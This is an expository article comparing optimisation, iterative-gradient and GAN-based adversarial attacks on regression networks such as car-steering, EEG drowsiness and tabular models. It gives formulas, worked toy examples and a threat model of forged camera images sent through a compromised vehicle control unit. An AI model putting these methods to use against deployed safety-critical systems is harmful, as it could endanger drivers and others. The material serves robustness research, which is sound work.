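# Adversarial attacks on regression models: optimisation, iterative gradient and GAN-based methods compared

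## What it means to attack a model that outputs a number

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to the network's input that makes the output wrong. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), for example, reviews nearly thirty attack methods but covers only classification. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the class. A regression model instead outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as a steering angle, a drowsiness score or a quality rating for a photograph. Regression models can also fail badly under attack. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks on an undefended model for the Wine dataset raised its root mean square error, roughly the typical size of its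 mistakes, from 0.75 to more than 15.

### A steering model and its input

A network that steers a car can, for example, take a road image from a front camera and output a single number between −1 and 1, negative for left and positive for right. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, trained three such networks on real road images of 128 by 128 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 49,152 numbers. The perturbation is the change an attacker adds to those numbers, and the deviation is the resulting change in the model's output.

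The attacker needs access to the image. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) assumes the attacker has taken over one of the car's electronic control units. Because the car's internal network does not authenticate messages, that unit can send forged camera images to the steering model.

To find a good perturbation, an attacker usually starts from a gradient. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the model's error changes as each weight changes, and the weights are adjusted to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For each of the 49,152 pixel values, this gradient gives the rate at which the steering output rises or falls as that value increases.

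Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with n, even though each input still moves by only ε. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a linear steering model has 49,152 weights, each 0.001 in size. A change of 0.01 per pixel then moves the steering output by 0.49, about a quarter of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.002. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to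 happen. They were studying classifiers, which use the sum as a score for choosing a label, whereas a linear regression model outputs the sum itself.

### Measuring the perturbation

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one component. (The L0 measure counts how many components change.) The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by one of these norms.

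Which attack looks better can depend on the choice of norm. For example, a toy model might have four inputs, with its output changing by 0.7, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.5 per unit change in each.

| Perturbation | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (0.14, 0.02, −0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| (0.10, 0.014, −0.071, 0.071) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

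In the top row, every input moves by the same amount, and only the sign of the gradient is used. In the middle row, each input moves in proportion to its gradient, which shifts the output further at an equal L2 norm. But this perturbation exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The bottom row shows it scaled down to fit that budget, where it shifts the output by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the signed perturbation. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation.

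### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither and can typically only submit inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses this division for attacks on trained models and covers transfer under a separate heading.

A perturbation transfers when it is made for one model but also succeeds against another. This matters because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) provided the first evidence of transfer, using classifiers of handwritten digits. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors on images with random noise larger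 than those alterations.

Attacks also differ in how many inputs each perturbation is meant to work on. A per-input perturbation fits a single image, so the attacker must compute a new one for every frame of a drive. A universal perturbation is meant to work on many inputs. It is harder to find, but the attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to each frame with almost no further computation.

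### No boundary to cross

Chernikova and colleagues attacked the steering task both as classification and as regression, which makes it fairly easy to see how class labels affect what counts as a successful attack. For classification, they split the scaled steering angle at −0.15 and 0.15, so every image was labelled left, straight or right. A shift from 0.14 to 0.16 then changes the class, while a shift from 0.20 to 0.90 does not, although the second would affect a moving car far more. Successes were simple to count, and against one of their two classifiers an L2 perturbation of 0.82 was enough for a 100% success rate.

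The regression version of the model drops the three-class output layer, so the attack's success can't be measured as the percentage of images misclassified. The reported results instead give how much the attack multiplied the model's squared error, which was 2.43 times for the median image, more than 20 times for the worst tenth, and 69 times at most. No particular factor in that range separates failed attacks from successful ones.

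A classifier divides the input space into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, note that regression tasks have no natural margin. They point out that in classification, even the largest possible change to the network's scores may leave the label unchanged. In regression, the attacker wants only a large change in the output, so any perturbation that moves the output succeeds to some degree.

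Several provable defences for classifiers rest on the requirement that a tiny perturbation should not change the label at all. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, argue that this requirement makes no sense for regression, because the output has to respond somewhat to any change in the input. A model that always outputs the same number would meet the requirement and be safe from attack, but it would be useless.

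A regression model has no class boundary to cross, so the attacker must choose which way to push the output and how far. In classification, a targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The nearest equivalent of a targeted attack on a steering model is to aim for a particular value, or at least for left or right. The attacker can instead push the output away from the correct answer in either direction, as Chernikova and colleagues did by maximising the squared error. Attackers often do not know the correct answer, however, and use the model's own output in its place. Balda and colleagues noticed that the squared error and its gradient are then both zero at the start, so the attacker must take a small random step before there is a gradient to follow. Even when the attacker chooses a direction, the output may not move that way. In the tests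 of *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving models that aims to steer the car to the right, all the rival methods occasionally pushed one model's output in an unintended direction. A measure that ignores the sign of the deviation would count those cases as successes.

A regression model has no decision boundary, so experimenters usually choose how large a deviation must be for an attack to count as successful. Deng and colleagues call this cutoff the adversarial threshold. The attack success rate is then the share of attacked inputs whose deviation exceeds it.

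Deng and colleagues also held that some attacks cannot be used on regression models because they depend on decision boundaries or on the layer that produces class probabilities. One example they gave was the attack in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their claim seems too strong, since Chernikova and colleagues had already adapted this attack to models that predict steering angles by replacing its classification term with a squared error.

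### Two different problems

Write x for the input, r for the perturbation and f for the model. An attacker can set out to solve either of two problems:

- **Smallest perturbation:** minimise ‖r‖ subject to |f(x + r) − f(x)| ≥ d, for a chosen deviation d.
- **Largest deviation:** maximise |f(x + r) − f(x)| subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε, for a chosen budget ε.

In both, x + r must still be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

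Balda and colleagues show how the pair arises in classification. The attacker wants a perturbation that changes the label and stays within the budget, but none exists when the decision boundary is too far away. The attacker must then either accept that the label may not change or exceed the budget, which may make the perturbation visible to people. The same conflict arises in regression when the attacker requires a minimum deviation. In the toy model above, an L2 budget of 0.2 can shift the output by at most 0.2, so a required deviation of 0.3 is impossible.

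For a single input and a single norm, exact solutions to the two problems would contain the same information, because a curve of the largest achievable deviation against the budget also gives the smallest budget for each deviation. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses this relationship for defence. It bounds how far the output of a smoothed model, which averages over random noise, can move within an L2 radius. Because the bound increases with the radius, a simple search can find the largest radius at which the shift provably stays within a chosen tolerance.

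In practice, attacks only approximate these solutions, and a published experiment often gives one point per method, at different places along the curve. Suppose one method stops as soon as the steering output has moved by 0.3, while another uses a full L-infinity budget of 0.01 and moves it by 0.5. The larger deviation is little evidence that the second method is better, since the first stopped on purpose. The perturbations may also differ greatly in size. Changing all 49,152 values by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 2.2, whereas 90% of the perturbations in the regression attack of Chernikova and colleagues, on images of the same dimensions, had an L2 norm below 0.57. Balda and colleagues found that if the model is replaced by a linear approximation and the norm is kept the same, both problems produce perturbations that point the same way and differ only in length. A comparison of two methods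 can therefore amount to comparing a short perturbation with a long one. Ranking the methods requires using the same norm and fixing either the budget or the deviation.

### Where the three families come from

Three families of attack dominate the comparisons on regression models, and all of them began with image classifiers.

Optimisation-based attacks search, separately for each input, for a perturbation that minimises an objective. Szegedy and colleagues began this line of work in 2013 with a version of the smallest-perturbation problem. They looked for the smallest L2 change that would make the model output a label they had chosen. They could not solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise the classification loss plus the size of the perturbation multiplied by an adjustable weight. In one set of results, the network AlexNet labelled unrelated photographs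 "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

The iterative fast-gradient attack (I-FGSM) repeatedly moves every input component by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the single step in 2014 as a quick way to approximate the largest effect possible within an L-infinity budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made it iterative in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, taking small steps and, after each one, moving any pixel outside the budget back to its edge.

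AdvGAN trains a generator network to output a perturbation in one forward pass, using a discriminator to score how realistic the perturbed input is. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* because optimising each image separately was slow. With AdvGAN, the attacker does most of the computation once, during training. The training objective is a sum of terms for attack success, realism and perturbation size, so AdvGAN does not solve either of the two problems in its pure form.

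Goodfellow's step needs only a training loss and its gradient, so Nguyen and Raff could apply it to regression networks unchanged. The objectives in Szegedy et al. and Xiao et al. include a target class, so they have to be changed for a steering model, which has no classes.

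## Optimisation and iterative gradient attacks on a numeric output

Optimisation-based and iterative gradient attacks on regression models differ mainly in which norm they suit and how many gradients they compute for each input.

### From a target class to a target shift

For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen label l, Szegedy and colleagues sought the perturbation r that

minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

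The second condition is called a box constraint. For a regression model, f(x) + t replaces the label, where t is the shift the attacker wants. If a steering model outputs 0.1 and t is 0.3, the target is 0.4. A negative t steers the car left. Overshooting the target rarely hurts the attacker, so for a positive t the condition usually becomes f(x + r) ≥ f(x) + t.

For a linear model, this problem has an exact solution as long as the box constraint doesn't interfere. Suppose a model has four inputs with weights w = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), and the desired shift in its output is 0.3. A perturbation r shifts the output by w·r, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. Among perturbations of equal L2 norm, the one in the direction of w gives the largest shift. The smallest sufficient perturbation is therefore 0.3w/‖w‖₂² = 0.3w/10.5, or about (0.086, −0.029, 0.014, 0.014), with an L2 norm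 of about 0.093.

Neural networks have no such formula. Szegedy and colleagues therefore turned the label condition into a penalty, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l) inside the box for different values of c. Raising c shortens the perturbation until the attack fails, so the best value is the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. The paper describes a search for the smallest c, which looks like a slip. The method would be exact for a convex loss, but it is only approximate for neural networks, which are not convex in general.

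Deng and colleagues adapted this attack to steering by setting the target to f(x) + Δ and dropping the adjustable weight. Their version minimises

‖r‖₂ + J(clip(x + r), f(x) + Δ),

where J is the loss between the model's output and the target, and clip moves any out-of-range pixel value back into the valid range. They used Adam, an optimiser common in network training, for at most 100 iterations per image.

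If J is the squared error, the missing weight matters. This can be derived for a linear model. The best perturbation is parallel to w, so only its length s remains to be chosen, and the objective becomes s + (s‖w‖₂ − t)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

s‖w‖₂ = t − 1/(2‖w‖₂).

The left side is the shift in the output, so the output stops short of the target by 1/(2‖w‖₂). In the example, ‖w‖₂ is about 3.24, so the output moves by 0.146 instead of 0.3. The squared error is almost flat close to the target, so moving further adds more to the norm than it removes from the error.

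For less sensitive models, this objective is lowest when the image is unchanged. For example, the linear steering model with 49,152 weights of 0.001 has an L2 weight norm of about 0.22, so the formula gives a shortfall of about 2.3. This is more than the whole steering range from −1 to 1, so the minimum is at zero perturbation. Multiplying the squared error by a constant c reduces the shortfall to 1/(2c‖w‖₂), which is never zero.

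Nonlinear models have the same problem. If a perturbation overshoots the target, the attacker can scale it back until the output hits the target exactly, which lowers both terms of the loss. The true minimum therefore never lies beyond the target. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the deviation exceeded 0.3, and they used the same symbol for this threshold and for the target shift. If the two were equal, an attack that fully minimised the loss would never succeed, yet their optimisation attack succeeded on more than 90% of images for every model. This suggests that the code used a different loss or scaling, aimed beyond the threshold, or stopped while the output was past the target.

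### The Carlini–Wagner attack with a numeric target

Using a hinge loss instead of Chernikova and colleagues' squared error removes the shortfall. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack with this loss and called the result CW-R. They attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity.

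CW-R handles the box constraint by changing the variable. Instead of searching over the perturbed input x′ directly, it searches over a variable ω and sets

x′ = ½(tanh(ω) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever ω is, and the optimiser needs no clipping. However, inputs near the ends of the range become harder to move, because the rate of change of x′ with respect to ω is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for an input at 0.5 but only about 0.02 for an input at 0.99.

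The objective is then

‖x′ − x‖₂ + c·max(f(x) + t − f(x′), 0).

The second term, the hinge loss, equals the distance the output still has to move and is zero once the output reaches the target. For a linear model, this avoids the shortfall when c is large enough. Below the target, lengthening the perturbation by one unit adds 1 to the norm and subtracts c‖w‖₂ from the penalty. If c‖w‖₂ is greater than 1, lengthening lowers the total until the output reaches the target, so the minimum lies exactly there. If it is less than 1, the minimum is at zero perturbation. In the example, any c above about 0.31 gives the exact solution, whereas a squared error would leave some shortfall at every finite c.

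A neural network's gradient varies from place to place, so the attacker doesn't know in advance which c is large enough. CW-R finds a value by binary search:

1. Start with a random ω, c = 0.01, and a search range for c from 0 to 10,000.
2. Take M gradient steps on ω. Whenever the output has reached the target, save x′ if it is closer to x than any earlier success.
3. If the round succeeded, make c the new upper end of the range. If it failed, make c the new lower end. Then move c to the midpoint.
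4. After nine rounds, return the closest success.

Within a round, the hinge term first pushes the output towards the target. Once the output reaches the target, the hinge term has no gradient, and the norm term alone pulls x′ back towards the original. If the output drops below the target again, the hinge term pushes it back up. In a well-behaved run, the output therefore hovers around the target while the perturbation shrinks.

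Nine rounds give only a coarse search. If c = 0.01 fails and every later value succeeds, the search tries 5,000, then 2,500, and ends at about 39. In the linear example, all of these later values are far above the 0.31 needed. This would not affect an exact optimiser, but with ordinary gradient steps a large c also makes each step towards the target larger, so the run can jump well past the target and save a perturbation longer than necessary. Unlike the steps above, the published pseudocode also moves c to the midpoint before updating the range. If followed literally, it would never try a value below 5,000 after failing at 0.01.

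Meng and colleagues first state the goal relative to the true value y, as f(x′) ≥ y + t, but their algorithm and success measure use the model's output f(x) instead of y. This matters when the model is inaccurate. If it already overestimates drowsiness by 0.1, an attack has to raise the output by only 0.2 to reach a target 0.3 above the true value.

### Signed steps

Kurakin and colleagues describe the single signed step as the exact solution to an approximate problem, in which a linear approximation at x replaces the loss. Computing the step takes one run of backpropagation.

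Meng and colleagues' regression version of the iterative attack, IFGSM-R, takes steps of size α and uses the same hinge loss as CW-R, written here as ℓ. It starts from x′₀ = x and repeats

x′ₘ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₘ − α·sign(∇ℓ(x′ₘ))).

The clipping enforces the budget ε. For pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues also use it to enforce the valid range:

Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

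With a budget of 8, for example, a pixel that starts at 250 can move anywhere from 242 to 255.

The hinge loss also stops the attack once the output reaches the target. Below the target, the gradient of ℓ is −∇f, so each step adds α·sign(∇f) to the input. At or above the target, ℓ and its gradient are zero, so the remaining iterations leave the input unchanged. The output can therefore overshoot the target by at most about the amount one step changes it.

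In the linear example, the absolute values of the weights sum to 5, so each step of 0.01 shifts the output by 0.05, and six steps give the desired shift of 0.3.

| Method | Perturbation | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed steps | (0.06, −0.06, 0.06, 0.06) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Smallest L2 perturbation | (0.086, −0.029, 0.014, 0.014) | 0.093 | 0.086 |

As in the earlier toy model, each method is best in its own norm. The signed perturbation is 30% longer in L2, but the other perturbation's largest component is 43% bigger. The signed perturbation reaches 0.3 with the smallest possible limit on the change per input, 0.06. With any lower limit, changing all four inputs as far as allowed gives less than 0.3.

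The gap in L2 can be much larger for images. For a linear model with n inputs, the signed perturbation is √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times as long as the shortest one, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This ratio is 1 if all weights have the same size, but it approaches √n if one weight dominates, which is about 222 for 49,152 inputs. Meng and colleagues compared their two attacks by L2 distortion, which CW-R minimises directly and IFGSM-R does not. The comparison therefore favours CW-R even if both attacks search equally well.

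### What the loss changes, and what it doesn't

Much of the design of classification attacks goes into choosing a loss. For signed steps on a model with one output, the choice matters much less, as the chain rule shows. Any differentiable loss L that depends on the input only through the output has the gradient

∇L = L′(f(x′))·∇f(x′).

When a loss depends on the input only through the model's numeric output f, its gradient is ∇f multiplied by a single number, the derivative of the loss with respect to f. Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of that number, so squared and logarithmic losses that push the output the same way produce identical signed steps. The loss affects only whether the output goes up or down and when the attack stops.

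The squared error and the hinge loss can still differ once the output passes the target. With a squared error around the target, the gradient reverses and the next step moves the output back, so signed steps of fixed size make it jump back and forth across the target. The hinge loss leaves the input where it is.

This argument doesn't apply to optimisation attacks, because the optimiser adds the gradient of the loss to the gradient of the perturbation's norm, so their relative sizes matter. It also fails for models with several outputs. If a model outputs both steering and speed, the loss determines how much weight each one gets, so different losses can give different gradient signs. The same is true of classifiers, which have one score per class.

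The chain rule also shows why untargeted attacks need the random start that Balda and colleagues recommend. The gradient of the squared deviation, (f(x′) − f(x))², is

2(f(x′) − f(x))·∇f(x′),

which is zero at x′ = x however sensitive the model is, so a signed attack that starts there never moves.

For a single output, the random starting point also determines the direction of the attack, because the gradient of the squared deviation pushes the output further in whichever direction the random change first moved it. In a linear model both directions work equally well. For a steering model that outputs 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, an upward attack can add at most 0.1, while a downward attack has much more room. An attacker who doesn't care about direction should therefore try both, which takes twice as many gradient computations. Choosing a target shift in advance avoids the zero gradient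 without a random starting point.

An attacker who knows the correct answer y can maximise (f(x′) − y)² instead. The gradient at x is then nonzero unless the model is exactly right or locally flat. The attack increases the model's existing error, so if the model steers slightly too far left, the attack pushes it further left.

### Solving the linearised problem directly

Balda and colleagues also worked out attacks that replace the model near x with its linear approximation and solve the resulting problem with a formula. For one output with gradient w, the largest shift within a budget ε depends on the norm:

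| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | ±εw/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ |
| L-infinity | ±ε·sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| L1 (the sum of absolute changes) | ±ε on the input with the largest absolute weight | ε·max\|wᵢ\| |

The L-infinity row is the single signed step. Under an L1 budget, the best attack changes only one input.

Models with many outputs are harder to attack this way. A network that colours greyscale photographs, for example, outputs values for every pixel. Its gradient is a matrix, the Jacobian J, with one row per output and one column per input, and the attacker looks for the perturbation r that maximises ‖Jr‖₂. Under an L2 budget, the solution is the direction that J stretches most. Under an L-infinity budget, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Balda and colleagues instead chose the sign of each input's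 perturbation in turn, starting with the inputs that had the greatest effect. This method is fast but not guaranteed to be optimal.

The Jacobian can also be too large to store. The paper estimates that it would hold around 800 billion values for an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, working on 680 by 480 colour images. The paper's less demanding method linearises the squared error instead of the model, so each step needs only an ordinary gradient. The iterative version takes T steps, each using a new linear approximation and limited to a norm of ε/T.

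On the colouring network, repeating the approximation lowered the output's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, by more than 10 decibels on average over 20 images. That corresponds to at least a tenfold increase in mean squared error. One explanation is that the network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single linear approximation soon becomes inaccurate.

Another explanation, however, would apply even to a perfectly linear network. At a random starting perturbation r̃, the gradient of ‖Jr‖₂² is 2JᵀJr̃. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by JᵀJ is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that J stretches most. Repeated gradient steps can therefore improve an attack on a many-output model simply by finding a better direction. With one output, JᵀJr̃ is a multiple of w, so the first step already finds the right direction. The 10-decibel gain is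 thus weak evidence that a steering model would benefit from more steps. On an autoencoder for handwritten digits, the one-shot attack that used the full Jacobian was competitive even with the iterative ones, which fits this explanation.

In *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021) applied linearisation to tabular data, where inputs are separate quantities such as a flight's speed and distance. Their limit on the perturbation typically takes the covariance of the inputs into account, so an input that naturally varies more can change more. They first solved the linearised problem with a formula, which gives a perturbation r. Under the linear approximation, r and −r are equally good, so they ran the network on both and kept whichever moved the output further from the true value. This step needs two extra predictions and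 no random start.

They tested the attack on three public datasets and one industrial dataset of flight arrival times, and compared it with Gaussian, uniform and binary random noise of the same size. The table gives the average deviation under an L2 budget. Units differ between datasets, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

| Dataset | Budget | Random noise | Attack | Attack at twice the budget |
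|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.1 | 0.0013–0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 |
| Red wine quality | 0.1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Abalone age | 0.05 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.1 | 0.0026–0.0027 | 0.0118 | 0.0240 |

The attack beat random noise in every test, by a factor of about three on the power plant data and at least twelve on the abalone data. Random noise sometimes moved the prediction closer to the truth, so it hardly changed the average error. On the flight data, noise at a budget of 0.1 raised the mean error from 0.0092 to 0.0096, while the attack raised it to 0.0209.

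Beating random noise is a fairly weak test of an attack, though. For a linear model with four equally scaled inputs, a perturbation along the gradient shifts the output about 2.4 times as far as an average random one of equal L2 norm. The power plant data has four inputs, so any method that followed the gradient would achieve most of the advantage there. With 49,152 inputs, the factor is about 280, so an image attack can beat random noise by a wide margin and still be far from the best attack available.

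The last two columns are more useful for judging whether a longer search would help. Doubling the budget almost exactly doubled the deviation on three of the four datasets, as it would for a linear model. For the wine network, the deviation increased by 75%. Gupta and colleagues also refined their solution with further gradient steps, which improved it only marginally. This is expected if the networks are nearly linear at these budgets, because the formula is then already close to the best answer.

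The choice of norm also affected the flight results. At a nominal budget of 0.1, the average deviation was 0.0095 under L1, 0.0118 under L2 and 0.022 under L-infinity. The L1 attack changes only one input but produced about 80% of the L2 deviation, so a single input probably accounts for much of the network's sensitivity.

Linearisation also makes it easy to attack only some of the inputs, for example by leaving out categories such as the airline. The attacker has to solve the problem again for the remaining inputs, not just delete part of the full perturbation. Suppose the first input of the linear example cannot be changed and the L2 budget is 0.1. Deleting the first component of the full solution shifts the output by only 0.046, because most of the budget went to that component. Solving again for the other three inputs shifts it by 0.122.

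### How many gradients, and when more of them help

Published attacks differ greatly in how much computation they use per input. The number of gradient evaluations is a reasonable common measure because each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

| Attack | Gradients per input |
|---|---|
| Single linearised step, one output | 1 |
| Signed steps, Deng and colleagues | 5 |
| Signed steps, Kurakin and colleagues, budget of 16 out of 255 | 20 |
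| Adam optimisation, Deng and colleagues | up to 100 |
| IFGSM-R, Meng and colleagues | 25 per budget, or 750 to try all 30 budgets |
| CW-R, Meng and colleagues | 9M, for M steps per round |

Meng and colleagues report that CW-R needs much more computation than IFGSM-R, but the gap depends on how one counts the search over IFGSM-R's budgets. They tried 30 values of the budget ε, from 0.001 to 0.03. If an attacker runs all 30 on one input, CW-R needs more computation only when each of its rounds has more than 83 steps. IFGSM-R could not reach the largest budgets, since its 25 steps of 0.001 can move an input by at most 0.025.

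For the steering attacks, the iteration limits of 5 for signed steps and 100 for Adam overstate the difference in running time. Deng and colleagues found that Adam added only 1.7 to 4 times as much delay per image as signed steps, which suggests that many Adam runs stopped early.

Extra gradients are of little use on a linear model with one output, because the first gradient already gives the best direction. They help when the gradient changes within the budget. Consider a model with two inputs whose output shifts by

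2r₁ + r₂ − 30r₁r₂,

with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. At the start the gradient is (2, 1), so a single signed step raises both inputs by 0.1. The three terms then cancel, and the output doesn't move at all.

Signed steps of 0.02 do much better. Both inputs rise for two steps, then the gradient for the second input turns negative and the attack begins to lower that input. After five steps the perturbation is (0.10, −0.02) and the shift is 0.24. After nine steps the perturbation is (0.10, −0.10) and the shift is 0.40, the largest possible within the budget.

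The number of steps therefore matters separately from their size. Five steps of 0.02 are just enough to reach the edge of the budget, but they leave none to correct an input that first moved the wrong way. Balda and colleagues take T steps of size ε/T, which would give a shift of 0.24 here. Kurakin and colleagues allow up to a quarter more steps than the minimum needed to reach the edge and use clipping to enforce the budget. Here that allows one extra step, which gives a shift of 0.28.

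The gradient can change more within a larger budget, so a longer search should usually help more as the budget grows. Kurakin and colleagues found some evidence of this on an ImageNet classifier. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, but raising the budget to 32 out of 255 brought almost no further drop. Their iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than the single step over much of that range. This evidence is indirect for regression because a classifier has many outputs and its loss adds its own curvature.

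More steps don't guarantee a better result. Signed steps and Adam both rely on local gradients, so both can settle on a perturbation that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Several random starts can help but require computing more gradients. Adam has an advantage near a solution because it can take smaller steps for inputs that need only fine adjustment, while the signed attack moves every input with a nonzero gradient by α.

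Comparing five signed steps with up to 100 Adam steps therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of a longer search. Giving both attacks the same norm, budget and number of gradients would separate these effects. A check that needs less computation is to halve the budget of a single-step attack on a one-output model. If the deviation does not roughly halve, the model is noticeably curved in that direction, and a longer search is worth trying.

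## Neural networks trained to generate perturbations

Signed steps and Adam start a new search for every input. AdvGAN instead does most of its computation once, while training its generator.

### Training and using AdvGAN

AdvGAN uses three networks. The generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs an estimate of the probability that the image is unaltered. The third network is the attacked model f, whose weights stay frozen.

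The training objective of Xiao and colleagues has three terms, each averaged over the training images:

- The fooling loss is ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t), where ℓ is the attacked model's own training loss and t is the class the attacker wants.
- The realism loss is log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). Training the discriminator raises this term, and training the generator lowers it.
- The size loss is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). This hinge stays at zero until the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds c.

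The total is the fooling loss plus α times the realism loss plus β times the size loss. One training step works roughly as follows:

1. The generator produces a perturbation for each image in a batch and adds it to that image. Xiao and colleagues used batches of 128.
2. The discriminator scores the original and perturbed images, and its weights change to separate the two groups better.
3. The attacked model processes the perturbed images. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the total loss back through f and D, and only the generator's weights change.

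The third step computes the same input gradient that a signed attack would use to perturb one image, but AdvGAN uses it to adjust weights that it applies to every image.

The attacker needs the model's gradients to train the generator but afterwards needs only the generator, a setting Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box. They report that AdvGAN produced 1,000 perturbed images in under 0.01 seconds, not counting the generator's training, compared with 0.06 seconds for the single signed step and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack.

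An attacker without access to the target's gradients can first train a substitute model to copy the target's outputs. A substitute trained only on ordinary images may behave differently from the target on perturbed ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the generator and retraining the substitute on the target's outputs for newly perturbed images. On one classifier of handwritten digits, this raised the attack's success rate from 30.7% to 93.4%. To copy a regression model, an attacker could train the substitute on the squared difference between its output and the target's.

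### Aiming at a number

For steering models, Deng and colleagues replaced the fooling loss with

J(f(x′), f(x) + Δ),

where x′ is the perturbed image and J measures the distance between the model's output and the target. They added the realism loss with a weight of 1 and dropped the size loss. Instead, they clipped every change to between −0.3 and 0.3. With 49,152 pixel values between 0 and 1, this allows an L2 norm of up to about 67, so within that wide limit only the realism loss discourages large perturbations.

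The realism loss also constrains the generator less when the target is a steering model than when it is a classifier. Xiao and colleagues compared each perturbed image with real images of the same class, which discourages the generator from turning one digit into another. Steering images have no classes, so a discriminator that compares them with road images in general would accept any convincing road. In principle, a generator could satisfy both loss terms by making a straight road look like a bend, in which case the model's new output would be correct for the new image.

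A single generator also has to perturb many images, so it will usually miss the target slightly on each. If J is the squared error, the attacked outputs will tend to scatter on both sides of f(x) + Δ. If Δ also equals the adversarial threshold, the attack could fail by a small margin on about half the images. The attacker can avoid this by aiming beyond the threshold or by using a hinge loss that penalises only outputs short of the target. The generator works only for the Δ used in training, so shifting outputs in the opposite direction requires a second generator or one that takes Δ as an input.

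In the universal variant, the generator outputs one perturbation for all images. Deng and colleagues took the idea from Poursaeed and colleagues and built it on the AdvGAN architecture. If the output does not depend on the image, the generator stores a single vector v indirectly. An attacker can also optimise v directly by minimising the average of J(f(x + v), f(x) + Δ) over the training images.

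If the model is linear, a universal perturbation can be as strong as one made for each input, because every input has the same gradient. It becomes weaker when gradients differ. For example, if the output shifts by 3r₁ + r₂ on one image and by −r₁ + r₂ on another, no single perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 produces the largest possible shift on both.

| Perturbation | Shift on first image | Shift on second image |
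|---|---|---|
| Best for each image separately | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Single perturbation with the highest average shift, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Single perturbation with the highest minimum shift, (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the attacker needs to raise the output by at least 0.15, a separate perturbation for each image succeeds, but no single perturbation within the budget works on both. The task is easier if a shift in either direction is acceptable, since (0.1, −0.1) raises the first output by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2.

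### Two ideas under one name

AdvGAN combines two independent ideas. It spreads the computation needed to search for perturbations over a training set, and it uses a discriminator to keep the results realistic.

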